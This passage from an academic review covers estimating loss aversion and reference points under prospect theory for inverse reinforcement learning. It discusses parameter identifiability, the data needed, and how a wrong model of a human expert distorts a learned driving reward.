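To estimate loss aversion, an observer has to know which outcomes the expert counts as losses. Most inverse methods set the reference point x₀ to zero. Ratliff and Mazumdar mention the status quo, past experience and recent expectations as reference points that people use, but they also use zero in their experiments. Zero is also used outside inverse reinforcement learning. *An economic decision-making model of anticipated surprise with dynamic expectation* (2021) describes it as the typical baseline in prospect theory, and *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses it to study the choices of language models. *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation* (2020) is an exception, because its recommender model gives each user their own reference point.

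Zero is a reasonable guess for prize money that a person has not yet received, but nobody compares a journey with one that takes no time at all. Suppose a traveller can take the main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a short cut that takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal chances. The outcome is the number of minutes saved relative to the reference time. With the 1992 medians, the CPT values are:

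| Reference time | A 30-minute journey is | Main road | Short cut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual time, 40 minutes | a gain of 10 | 7.6 | 5.9 | main road |
| expected time, 30 minutes | neither | 0 | −4.6 | main road |
| best possible time, 20 minutes | a loss of 10 | −17.1 | −14.3 | short cut |

A traveller who hopes for 20 minutes gambles on the short cut because it offers the only chance of avoiding a loss. An observer who assumed a reference of 40 minutes would have to change the other parameters to explain that choice, for example by raising α above about 1.25. The traveller would then appear to have an unusual taste for large gains.

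### Five candidates and the traces they leave

An observer can distinguish several of the possible rules by repeating one choice with different values of m. The traveller chooses between a sure journey of m minutes and a gamble with equal chances of taking m − 10 or m + 10 minutes. If v is linear on each side of a fixed reference of 40 minutes and the traveller doesn't distort probabilities, the two options tie at m = 25 and m = 55, because each gamble then lies entirely on one side of the reference. The preference for the sure journey is strongest at m = 40, so the observer can find x₀ from this peak without knowing λ. With the 1992 medians, the peak is still within a minute of the reference.

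If the reference is the status quo, the peak is at the traveller's usual time. It moves after a lasting change in that time, such as one caused by a year of roadworks, but not when the observer adds new options or the traveller has had a lucky week.

Some people may instead measure outcomes against what they can be sure of getting. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, call this rule MaxMin. The person looks at the worst outcome of each option and takes the best of these as the reference. In the sliding test, the sure journey is then always the reference, so the traveller resists the gamble equally at every m and no peak appears. This traveller's attitude to one option also changes when the observer alters the worst outcome of another.

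The economists Kőszegi and Rabin proposed that people compare outcomes with their expectations. In one version of their model, the reference point is the option's own distribution of outcomes, so an even chance of 100 or nothing feels like a 25% chance of gaining 100, a 25% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of no change. Such a person also resists the sliding gamble everywhere. The observer can distinguish this rule from MaxMin by changing the odds but not the outcomes. If the short cut starts to take 20 minutes on 80% of days, the best guaranteed time is still 30 minutes, but anyone planning to use the short cut now expects 24 on average. News about the odds should therefore shift the line between gains and losses. *When a Gain Becomes a Loss* uses experiments and a survey of 4,606 people to link optimistic beliefs about future wealth to riskier investment choices. Its explanation is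 that a sure gain can feel like a loss to someone who expected more.

People's goals affect where they stop. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, describe a long debate about New York taxi drivers who may aim for a certain income each day. Loss aversion puts a kink in such a driver's preferences at the target, so daily earnings should bunch around it, and the driver may go home early on days when fares are good. If the driver were offered a series of gambles during the day, the point at which the driver was most cautious would shift by exactly the amount already earned.

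A reference point that moves with past outcomes can be detected by comparing how people make the same choice after different histories. *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* found that people following a series of share prices used a reference point that mostly combined the first and last prices, with less weight on those between. Swapping the first price with one in the middle should therefore change what people count as a gain, even though the share's current price stays the same.

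### Why a free reference point explains everything

*Endogenizing Prospect Theory's Reference Point* (Schmidt and Zank, 2010) derives prospect theory from conditions on preferences under which a person's choices determine a unique reference point, so the theorist doesn't have to supply it. An observer who can offer suitable gambles over known outcomes can therefore, in principle, identify a stable reference point.

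The result doesn't extend to a reference that may differ from one decision to the next. Blow and Crawford prove that if the reference points can't be predicted from the data, some reference-dependent utility function fits virtually any record of what a consumer buys. In the journey example, an observer who can choose a new x₀ for every trip can explain each use of the main road with a reference of 40 minutes and each use of the short cut with one of 20, so no sequence of trips could contradict the model. Blow and Crawford also prove that predictable reference points are not enough if a person's preferences can change freely with the distance from the reference. Assuming a formula for v removes some of that freedom, but the conclusions then depend on the formula.

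The economist Farber treated each taxi driver's daily target as a hidden quantity to estimate. He found that a model with targets fitted better than one without them, but the estimated targets were unstable. Crawford and Meng later avoided this instability by replacing the hidden targets with proxies calculated from the data. Blow and Crawford reanalysed Farber's data driver by driver and found that targets for hours mattered more than targets for earnings. The reference-dependent model predicted better than the standard model for a significant fraction of drivers, but neither was clearly better overall.

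*Learning prospect theory value function and reference point of a sequential decision maker* (Nar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2017) addresses how to estimate v and x₀ together. No method can recover x₀ from a surprise-driven expert in an endless task, because that expert's choices don't depend on it. For an expert who judges the whole return, the observer first needs to know where zero lies on the reward scale.

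### Six rules and 139 people

Baillon and colleagues ran the most direct test of which rule people use. They had 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova each make 70 choices between two options with known odds. Each participant had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real. Those who did earned 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly wage.

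All the payoffs were positive, so which ones counted as losses depended on the rule for setting the reference point. In one question, option A paid 99 lei with probability 0.6 or 251 with probability 0.4, and option B paid 48 with probability 0.4 or 251 with probability 0.6. Suppose a person has α = β = 0.5 and λ = 2.25, doesn't distort probabilities, and values outcomes only as gains or losses relative to the reference. With a reference of zero, the options are almost tied, at 12.31 for A and 12.28 for B. MaxMin puts the reference at 99, and the person clearly prefers A, by 4.9 to 1.0. MinMax puts it at the lower of the two best outcomes, which is 251, so neither option offers a gain and the person prefers B.

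Baillon and colleagues chose the 70 questions to overlap as little as possible in what they measured. They then fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's parameters but pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's. The model estimates the rule along with α, λ, the choice precision and a probability weighting parameter. The last column below covers only the 107 people whom the model assigned to one rule with at least 50% probability.

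| Rule | Reference point | Share of people | Median λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| status quo | zero winnings | 30% | 1.51 |
| MaxMin | the better of the two worst outcomes | 30% | 2.24 |
| the option itself | all its possible outcomes | 20% | 2.23 |
| MinMax | the lower of the two best outcomes | 10% | 0.50 |
| expected value | the option's average | 6% | 2.44 |
| most likely outcome | the payoff with the highest probability | 1% | no one assigned |

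Zero was therefore the right reference for only about three people in ten. The two leading rules, the status quo and MaxMin, still accounted for 60% to 75% of people between them in the alternative models that kept some probability weighting. The share of people who used the option itself as their reference is less secure, because it fell from 20% to 10% when Baillon and colleagues removed probability weighting from the rules that give each option its own reference.

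Baillon and colleagues also predicted the answer to each question from the answers to the other 69, and got about 70% right. When they asked five questions twice, people gave the same answer 68.7% of the time. They take the similarity of these figures as a sign that only noise remained unexplained, but the two percentages measure different things. If people chose their favoured option equally reliably on every question, 68.7% agreement would mean that they chose it about 81% of the time, so a perfect model would predict about 81% of answers. The two figures should match only if people were certain about some questions and chose at random on the rest. Some participants may therefore have used a rule that the study did not test. It left out goals and past outcomes because those need information beyond the payoffs and odds.

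MaxMin would put the reference at 20 points in the cup-stacking study, which would explain why most people chose the stable tower. But the rule fails in the maze study, where it would put the reference at the sure 2 points. A 5% chance of 25 points then has a CPT value of about −1.4, yet 12 of the 17 participants took it. One rule therefore seems unlikely to fit everyone in every task.

### When the reference moves during the task

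Kleinberg, Kleinberg and Oren (2020), in *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents*, analyse a person who sees options one at a time, such as flats to rent, and must take each one or lose it for good. The reference is the best option so far, a rule they base on experiments by Schunk and Winter. Taking an option worth u after seeing a better one worth b has a felt value of

u − (λ − 1)·(b − u).

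(Kleinberg and colleagues write λ for what is λ − 1 here.) The person knows about this future regret and plans around it.

Suppose λ = 2.25, the flat on offer is worth 50, and the last flat will be worth 100 or 20 with equal chances. The last flat is worth 60 on average, so a person without loss aversion waits. A loss-averse person who has seen nothing better than the current flat values waiting at only 41.25, because the last flat may be worse, and so takes the current one. But a loss-averse person who has already passed up a flat worth 90 values the current flat at 0 and waiting at 16.25, and so waits.

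Both loss-averse people have the same parameters and the same options left. A model with a fixed reference cannot distinguish their situations, so it would treat their different choices as errors and underestimate the choice precision η. An observer can fix this by adding the best option so far to the state. The task then has an ordinary Bellman equation again, as Kleinberg and colleagues show. This takes more work in inverse reinforcement learning because the best flat so far depends on the unknown reward weights.

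Over a whole search, higher loss aversion makes people stop earlier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a person without loss aversion can end up with an option worth, on average, up to λ times what a loss-averse person gets, which is 2.25 times in this example. Adding an option at the start of the sequence can reduce the value of a loss-averse person's final choice by up to the same factor, whereas an extra option never hurts someone without loss aversion. An experimenter could use this as a test by showing some participants an attractive early option that they are likely to pass up.

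If the reference point is the best option so far, it is easy to track because each update needs only the old reference and the newest option. A learned expectation also works this way, and *Reference Points and Learning* (Beggs, 2015) shows that certain models of reinforcement learning lead to preferences with a similar recursive form. The share-price experiments in *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* are evidence against such rules, at least for investors. The first price kept its influence no matter how many others followed, so a model of these people would have to store it separately.

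### What the wrong reference does to λ

Suppose an expert with λ = 2 can accept or refuse an even chance of winning G or losing 100. To keep the algebra simple, v is straight on each side of the reference and the expert doesn't distort probabilities. An observer who assumes x₀ = 0 finds the smallest G that the expert accepts and divides it by 100 to estimate λ. If the true reference is r, anywhere between −100 and 100, the estimate is

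λ − (λ − 1)·|r|/100.

| True reference | Smallest acceptable prize | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2 |
| 50 or −50 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 100 or −100 | 100 | 1 |
| the gamble itself (Kőszegi and Rabin) | 300 | 3 |

Assuming a fixed reference that is too high or too low pulls the estimate of λ towards 1. People with the same λ but different references will therefore seem to differ in loss aversion. A person whose reference alternates between 0 and 50 will sometimes accept a prize of 175 and sometimes refuse it. A model with one fixed reference would fit a λ between 1.5 and 2, with a low η to account for the inconsistency. The observer can check for this error by raising the stakes. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, a reference of 50 would give an estimate of 1.95. An estimate that rises towards a limit as the stakes grow therefore suggests that the reference is wrong.

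If every outcome is positive, a model with x₀ = 0 has no losses from which to estimate λ, so the expert's loss aversion distorts the estimate of another parameter. Suppose a MaxMin expert with λ = 2 and a linear v chooses between 100 for sure and an even chance of G or nothing. The expert accepts the gamble only if G is at least 300. An observer who assumes x₀ = 0 would explain this with α = 0.63, and so would infer strong curvature even though the expert's v is linear.

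Even if the observer finds the right reference point, a person may not have a single λ. According to *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023), people who feel good about their reference point are often loss-averse, while those who feel bad about it often give more weight to gains. A change of reference point could therefore change the person's λ as well as the observer's estimate of it.

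## How much data do the estimates need?

Suppose the observer knows the reference point and every outcome is a sum of money with stated odds. Psychologists and economists have spent thirty years estimating λ from such lotteries. An IRL observer has more unknowns, so inverse reinforcement learning needs at least as much data as those estimates do.

### The smallest possible error

Take an expert who can accept or refuse an even chance of winning G or losing L. Felt value is linear, gains and losses get the same decision weight, and the expert accepts with probability

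p = 1 / (1 + exp(−η·(G − λL))),

where η includes the decision weight. If λ rises by a small amount Δ, p falls by about ηL·p(1 − p)·Δ. The share of acceptances that the observer sees in n choices has a sampling error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the second quantity by the effect of λ in the first gives

standard error of λ ≥ 1 / (ηL·√(n·p(1 − p))).

Suppose that ηL = 1, so that raising λ from 2 to 3 lowers the chance that the expert accepts a gamble to win 20 or lose 10 from 50% to 27%. If the expert has a 50% chance of accepting each gamble, the standard error of the estimate of λ is 2/√n after n choices. With a lot of data, no unbiased method can do better. The standard error is 0.2 after 100 choices and 0.58 after 12. With 12 choices and a true λ of 2, a 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.1, so the observer could not rule out an expert with no loss aversion (λ = 1).

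Gambles are less informative when the expert strongly favours accepting or rejecting them. If the expert accepts each gamble 90% of the time, 100 choices give a standard error of 0.33, the same as 36 choices on gambles the expert accepts half the time.

All of this assumes that λ is the only unknown. If η is also unknown, the added error in λ depends on which gambles the expert faced. If the expert finds half of them attractive and half unattractive to the same degree, an error in η has opposite effects on the two halves and barely changes the estimate of λ. If every gamble is attractive, a high acceptance rate can result from either low loss aversion or very consistent choices, and the error in λ triples.

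Estimating the curvature α takes more data. From near-indifferent choices about 50–50 gambles between a gain and a loss, the observer can learn only λ^(1/α), so an error in α carries over to λ. At the 1992 values, an error of 0.1 in α shifts the estimate of λ by 0.21. The observer can learn α from other questions, such as a choice between a sure gain and an even chance of a larger one. The last row of the table assumes that those choices are also near indifference, that the sure gains are as large as the losses in the mixed gambles, and that the observer already knows how the expert distorts a probability of one half.

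| Unknown parameters | Choices | Standard error of λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 100 at indifference | 0.20 |
| λ and η | 50 accepted 73% of the time, 50 accepted 27% | 0.23 |
| λ and η | 50 accepted 73% of the time, 50 accepted 88% | 0.77 |
| λ and α | 100 mixed gambles and 100 over gains | 0.47 |

The observer would need about 965 choices, roughly 310 mixed and 655 over gains, to bring the error in the last row back to 0.2. One extra parameter has multiplied the required data by almost ten. Gambles at longer odds would give more information about α, but only if the observer already knew γ.

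### A taste for accepting

Parameter recovery tests show how these trade-offs affect estimates in designs that researchers use. Walasek and Stewart (2021), in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, tested the most common design, in which people accept or refuse a series of 50-50 gambles. Their model is the one above plus a general bias towards accepting or refusing gambles, whatever the amounts.

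In the first simulation, each artificial participant judged 100 gambles, one for every combination of a gain and a loss from 2 to 20 dollars in steps of 2. Walasek and Stewart generated choices from 6,586 parameter settings, 50 times each, and fitted the same model to those choices. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%.

Most of the difficulty in estimating λ comes from the bias. If gambles are plotted with gains on the horizontal axis and losses on the vertical axis, a line separates those a person tends to accept from those they tend to refuse. The line's slope is 1/λ, and the bias shifts it up or down. Noisy answers determine the middle of the line quite well but leave its slope uncertain, and an error in the slope changes the estimates of λ and the bias together. The simulations recovered the area under the line, which is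 roughly the share of gambles accepted, almost perfectly.

The second simulation used the median estimates from a real experiment, with λ = 1.26, and 64 gambles with gains and losses from 6 to 20 dollars. Its estimates of λ had a standard deviation of 0.15. The simulated person was very consistent, with an η of almost 1 per dollar, so by the formula at the start of the section, the error should have been much smaller. But a consistent person finds most gambles easy, and by our calculation this one would accept only 13 of the 64 between 10% and 90% of the time. Even so, the standard error would have been about 0.05 if the observer had known the bias, whether or not it also knew η, so having to estimate the bias roughly tripled the error.

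The middle half of Walasek and Stewart's estimates of λ spanned 0.21 with 64 choices, 0.15 with 128 and 0.07 with 640, so the spread shrank at the usual rate, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices. They conclude that nobody can estimate an individual's λ reliably with this task, even from thousands of choices, but a spread of 0.07 is precise enough for many purposes. A stronger objection is practical: few people would answer 640 such questions with care.

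Leaving the bias out of the model is not safe either. When Walasek and Stewart reanalysed their own earlier experiments, a model without the bias fitted significantly worse for 15% to 48% of participants, depending on the experiment.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the bias corresponds to an unknown reward for taking the risky action. A driver entering a roundabout may dislike waiting, or may not want to hold up the cars behind, and either preference makes the driver pull out more often, whatever the risk. Lottery researchers can treat the bias as a nuisance, but for an IRL observer it is part of the reward, so the error it causes in λ is inherent to the problem.

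### Loss aversion without λ

The tests so far kept α and β equal. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) found in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* that if the two can differ, the model can produce loss aversion without λ. For example, with λ = 1, α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, a loss of 10 dollars has a felt value of −7.9, while a gain of 10 dollars has a felt value of 5.0.

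Spektor and Kellen (2018) explain in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models* that λ and β have such similar effects that a change in one can make up for a change in the other with almost no effect on the fit. For example, the 1992 pair, λ = 2.25 and β = 0.88, gives almost the same felt value for a loss of 10 dollars as λ = 1.79 and β = 0.98. For losses between 5 and 20 dollars, the felt values never differ by more than about 7%. An observer would need a great many choices, or a much wider range of losses, to tell the two pairs apart. Yet losses appear to count for more than twice as much as gains under the first pair, and only about 1.8 times as much under the second.

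Nilsson and colleagues solved the problem by setting β equal to α. Many later studies do the same, which also stops λ from depending on the unit of money. However, this assumes that people's felt value curves the same way for gains and losses, and researchers can no longer use the data to test that assumption. If someone's felt value curves differently for losses, the difference biases the estimate of λ.

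Spektor and Kellen call a model "sloppy" when its parameters are identifiable in theory but can substitute for each other in practice. Sloppiness depends on the questions asked as well as the model's formulas. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* applies this idea to CPT and finds that some parameter values are easier to recover than others, and that how well one parameter can be recovered depends on the values of the rest. It proposes measuring, before any data collection, how much the predicted choices respond to a small change in each parameter. The calculation at the start of this section did that for λ. An IRL researcher could do the same for a planned set of demonstrations by solving the forward problem a few extra times.

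### The same person, measured twice

Nobody knows a real person's true λ, so the nearest substitute for a parameter recovery test is to measure the same person twice.

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, estimated λ twice, about six months apart, for each person in a representative sample of American adults, using ten questions each time. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.38. If nobody's loss aversion had changed, noise would account for about 62% of the variation between people's estimates. Some people's loss aversion probably did change, so the true share of noise is likely to be smaller. Of those classed as loss-tolerant (λ below 1) in the first survey, 71% were classed the same way in the second, compared with about half expected from guessing.

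This result is respectable for the field. The same method gave correlations of 0.41 for risk aversion and 0.45 for time discounting, while more traditional measures of risk aversion gave only 0.26 to 0.33. The result is still a weak basis for telling a robot how one user feels about losses.

Noise of this size also hides relationships between λ and other traits. Walasek and Stewart simulated studies of 15 to 35 people in which true loss aversion correlated at 0.65 with a measure of brain activity. When they estimated λ from the accept-or-refuse task, the median correlation was 0.10, and single studies ranged from −0.73 to 0.77.

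Another check is to estimate λ from the same data with different methods. In *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee (2025) took ten accept-or-refuse datasets, with 686 people and more than 140,000 choices in total, and estimated each person's λ in four ways. Two of the methods fitted prospect theory, one by maximum likelihood and the other by Bayesian estimation. The third was a logistic regression on gains and losses, and the fourth was a drift-diffusion model, which also uses response times.

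The group medians did not differ significantly. For individuals, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four estimates averaged 0.76, and some methods classified about 30% of people as loss-averse while others did not. Each participant had made about 200 choices, more than almost any study of robots or drivers has collected per person.

The two prospect-theory fits ranked people almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995, but their correlation with the regression was only about 0.69, even though the two models are the same formula when felt value is linear. The rankings probably differ because the regression included an intercept, which is the same term as Walasek and Stewart's bias. The prospect-theory fits left it out and also kept λ below 5. Including or omitting this one nuisance parameter was apparently enough to change the ranking of much of the sample.

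### Six hundred estimates of λ

Averages over many people vary much less than estimates for one person. Walasek and Stewart's simulated estimates had a standard deviation of 0.15 for one person, while the mean of 50 people has a standard error of 0.02. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. They put the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that it lies between 1.82 and 2.10, so the famous estimate of 2.25 is somewhat high.

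That narrow interval is for the average over the literature and is a poor guide to any one study, let alone any one person. In the working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) put the standard deviation between papers at about 0.74, after allowing for sampling error. Under the skewed distribution they fitted, the true mean in a new study would fall between about 0.9 and 3.8 with 95% probability. Few features of the study designs explained the differences.

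The working paper also contains a sign that individual estimates are noisy. In 85 cases, researchers had reported both the mean and the median λ of their participants, and the means averaged 3.47 while the medians averaged 1.71. A few people may be extremely loss-averse, but noise alone would produce the same pattern. The regression estimates λ by dividing the effect of losses by the effect of gains, so a participant whose estimated effect of gains happens to be close to zero gets a very large λ.

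Brown and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis by Walasek and others, which fitted one model to the raw data from 19 experiments and found a lower mean λ of 1.31. About half the studies in the larger collection recruited from universities, and students may not be typical of the general public. When Chapman and colleagues offered an even chance of winning 10 dollars or losing 12, 28% of students accepted, compared with 60% of a representative sample of adults. Using a set of 20 questions, they classed 57% of adults as loss-tolerant, compared with 32% of students. A robot designer who assumes λ = 2 for the general public may therefore treat half the users as loss-averse when they are loss-tolerant.

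### Borrowing from other people

The lower limit on the standard error applies to unbiased estimates, so a researcher with few choices per person can get below it by accepting some bias. Researchers usually do this with a hierarchical model, which pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group mean. Baillon and colleagues used one to study reference points.

Suppose the true λs in a group have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and each person makes 12 ideal choices. An estimate from one person's choices alone has a standard error of 0.58. The hierarchical estimate puts a weight of about 0.52 on the person's own data and the rest on the group mean, which cuts the typical error to 0.42. But it also pulls the estimates for unusual people toward the group mean. Someone with a true λ of 1 would get an estimate of about 1.48 on average, and would look loss-averse.

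In a parameter recovery test, Nilsson and colleagues found that a hierarchical Bayesian method was somewhat more accurate than fitting each person separately. However, their simulated people all had the same parameters, which is the ideal case for pooling data across people. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports more reliable individual estimates from a related method.

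Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, tested pooling under harder conditions, with 64 real people. Each person chose between lotteries 138 times in one session and 138 times a week later, with amounts ranging from a loss of 1,000 euros to a gain of 1,200. The CPT model had seven parameters per person, which left about 20 choices per parameter in each session. Pooling brought a person's two sets of estimates closer together, but it did not raise the correlation between the sessions. When estimates from one session were used to predict choices in the other, pooling gave the observed choices a higher likelihood.

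These results are compatible. If two estimates for one person are 3 and 2, and the method halves their distance from a group mean of 2, they become 2.5 and 2. The gap between them halves, but so do the differences between people, so the method is no better at telling people apart. Scheibehenne and Pachur trace the problem to strong correlations between the parameters. When several combinations of parameters fit a person's choices about equally well, the model can move that person's estimates a long way towards the group mean with little loss of fit, which removes some real differences between people along with the noise.

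### Borrowing from other studies

A prior distribution based on earlier experiments works the same way, except that the group is the participants in those experiments. Spektor and Kellen tested such priors with simulated data, first on models of learning by trial and error. They based the simulations on a task in which each person made 100 choices. Two of their four models use one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones, so they closely resemble the surprise-driven expert with a linear v.

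The priors did not reliably improve parameter recovery in these models, and a fully Bayesian version did no better with a model of risky choice. The main cause was that the choices contained too little information. A prior based on which values of each parameter are common contains no information about how two parameters trade off, so it may not reduce the worst confusion between them. The earlier estimates that supply the prior also suffer from the same confusion. Spektor and Kellen found that small changes to the experiment helped more than any of the priors. They cite Broomell and Bhatia's *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data* (2014) for the related point that pooling helps most when the questions are informative but each person has answered too few of them.

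A prior can also come from the wrong population. If the observer uses the meta-analysis as the prior and has a dozen choices from an ordinary American adult, the prior may count for about half of the final estimate. For more than half of such adults, it would pull the estimate toward loss aversion that they do not have.

### Asking better questions

A good question, judged by the formula for the standard error, is close to the expert's point of indifference and has a large possible loss L, since the error is inversely proportional to L when η is fixed. The gamble must also include both gains and losses. *Theory as data compression* (2026), which compares models of risky choice, drops λ because none of its lotteries include both. It argues more broadly that an unbalanced set of questions can make one model easier to recover than another, so that a comparison between them reflects the choice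 of questions as well as the people answering them.

The observer can't find the point of indifference without knowing λ. Adaptive methods get around this by using previous answers to choose each question. Chapman and colleagues start from a flat prior over λ and risk aversion, and after every answer they compute which question would be most informative. Someone who keeps accepting gambles is soon offered ones with negative expected value. Some questions contain only gains, to help estimate the curvature, and others mix gains and losses. In their simulations, this method gave more accurate estimates than standard methods, especially for people who make many mistakes.

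With so few questions, the prior still affects the estimates. Chapman and colleagues' prior had a mean of λ = 2.3, so a loss-tolerant person has to answer several questions before the estimate falls below 1. In one group of students, 32% were classified as loss-tolerant based on 20 questions, but only 22% based on a set of 10. The shorter set also left out the questions with only losses and put the sure amount first, so the prior may not explain the whole difference.

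A participant who understands the method could also answer strategically to get better gambles later. Chapman and colleagues cite evidence that sophisticated participants don't do this, even when explicitly warned that they could. An expert who deals with the same learning robot every day would have more time to discover this strategy.

Walasek and Stewart object to adaptive questions on different grounds. They cite experiments in which the range of gains and losses on offer changed the estimate of λ, so two people who saw different questions may get different estimates for that reason alone. On this view, a study that compares people should ask them all the same questions. The objection has force, but a fixed list also introduces biases. Chapman and colleagues point to an earlier survey of the general population that reported a median λ of 2.38. None of its 56 lotteries had a negative expected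 value, so people had no chance to show that they were clearly loss-tolerant.

The wording of a mixed gamble also affects whether people take it. According to Walasek and Stewart, people are much more likely to choose a gamble over "0 dollars for sure" than to accept the same gamble when the alternative is to refuse it. Part of what looks like loss aversion in the accept-or-refuse task may therefore be a preference for doing nothing. People may also be less consistent in some kinds of choice than in others. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) allows for this with separate noise levels for gains, losses and mixed gambles. This is more realistic, but it adds parameters to estimate from the same answers.

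### What the robot and driving studies had

The next table applies the most favourable formula, 2/√n, to the human studies described earlier. It treats each decision as an even, mixed gamble at the point of indifference, with ηL = 1 and λ as the only unknown. If the expert chose twice as precisely, the error in the estimate of λ would be half as large.

| Study | Decisions | Smallest possible error of λ | Further obstacles |
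|---|---|---|---|
| yellow light (Kwon and colleagues) | 8 per person with stated odds | 0.71 | both outcomes were losses |
| supermarket routes (Suresh and colleagues) | 9 per person | 0.67 | unknown trade-off between minutes and infection |
| roundabout (Sun and colleagues) | 67 from all drivers together | 0.24 | the model counted every outcome as a gain |
| robot that pushes (Lin and colleagues) | at least 100 per person | 0.20 | half the people nearly always braced |
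| investment task (Shen and colleagues) | 240 per person | 0.13 | six parameters per person |

The first two studies had too few decisions to estimate one person's λ even under ideal conditions. The roundabout and robot studies had enough for a rough estimate if λ had been the only unknown, but their gambles were the wrong kind for estimating it. Only the investment task had close to the number of decisions that lottery researchers use, and even with about 200 choices per person, those researchers still disagree about who is loss-averse.

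Pooling data across people helps less here than in the laboratory. Participants in a lottery experiment all face the same amounts of money, so differences in their choices come from risk attitude and noise. Drivers also differ in their rewards, for example because one is in a hurry and another has a child in the back seat. A hierarchical model would therefore also need a group distribution for the reward weights, and it would have to separate differences in reward from differences in λ using one encounter per driver.

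Estimating λ from recordings of continuous behaviour depends on how many times the driver faced a real choice between a possible gain and a possible loss and was close to undecided. There may be few such choices even among thousands of measurements per driver. In Walasek and Stewart's experiment, only 13 of the 64 gambles were close to undecided, although researchers had chosen them for the purpose.

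## What happens to the learned reward when the model of the expert is wrong?

With so few informative choices, an observer has to assume much of the expert's attitude to risk instead of estimating it. Most IRL methods assume that the expert is risk-neutral, and a few assume prospect theory with parameters from earlier studies. If the assumption is wrong, the method usually still finds a reward that fits the recorded behaviour, but the reward is distorted.

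### A rare crash that looks expensive

Suppose a driver can take the main road, which adds a few minutes for certain, or a short cut with a small chance of a crash. The driver considers a crash as bad as 100 minutes of delay. Felt value is linear, and the driver counts both the delay and the crash as losses from zero, so the driver differs from a risk-neutral one only in distorting probabilities, with δ = 0.69. The driver gives a 1% chance of a crash a weight of about 0.04, and so accepts up to 4 minutes of delay to avoid it.

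A risk-neutral observer who knows the odds concludes that a crash costs 397 minutes. As long as the risk stays at 1%, this reward predicts the driver perfectly. It fails when the risk changes:

| Chance of a crash | Longest delay the driver accepts | Longest delay under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| 1% | 4.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| 10% | 17 minutes | 40 minutes |
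| 30% | 33 minutes | 119 minutes |

On an icy day with a 10% risk, a self-driving car that used the learned reward would make detours more than twice as long as the driver would accept. On a very safe road, it would take risks that the driver would make a detour to avoid. Detecting the error would require recordings at several levels of risk, rather than of one road in one kind of weather.

An observer with the right model recovers the true cost of 100 minutes. A car that plans with that cost and the true odds accepts only 1 minute of delay to avoid a 1% risk, while the driver accepts 4. Someone still has to decide whether to correct the driver's distortion as a mistake or respect it as a preference.

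Now suppose that the driver is risk-neutral and considers a crash as bad as 397 minutes of delay. An observer who assumes δ = 0.69 infers that a crash is as bad as 100 minutes, and the last two columns of the table swap. The observer expects this driver to accept 17 minutes of delay to avoid a 10% risk of a crash, but the driver would accept 40. Wrongly assuming prospect theory causes errors as large here as wrongly leaving it out, and it makes the car not cautious enough when the risk is high.

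### Inferring rewards from simulated biased experts

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so researchers use simulated experts to measure how much a wrong model of the expert distorts the learned reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, built a range of biases into the Bellman equation and tested how well an observer could infer the reward. They evaluated the inferred reward itself, whereas Ratliff and Mazumdar, who tested a deliberately wrong entropic model, evaluated only the policy.

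The "prospect bias" studied by Chan and colleagues is much simpler than CPT. It replaces each step's reward r with log(1 + r) if r is positive and with −c·log(1 + |r|) if r is negative, where c represents loss aversion. The expert then maximises the expected sum of these transformed rewards using the true probabilities, which, as they note, is the same as solving the task with a different reward. Their expert is therefore risk-neutral about the transformed rewards and cannot show the common ratio effect. The results for prospect bias cover curvature and loss aversion but not distorted probabilities.

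The main experiment used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. The score was the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. An observer that ignores the behaviour gives each reward function a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16. An observer that becomes confident in a wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9, which is worse than ignoring the behaviour.

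Chan and colleagues found that inference could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations when the observer treated biased experts as merely noisy, with a choice precision of 10. The harm from using the wrong model was far greater than the differences between correctly modelled biases. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noise. This suggests that using rough CPT parameters would be better than treating the expert as noisy, provided that the expert really follows CPT.

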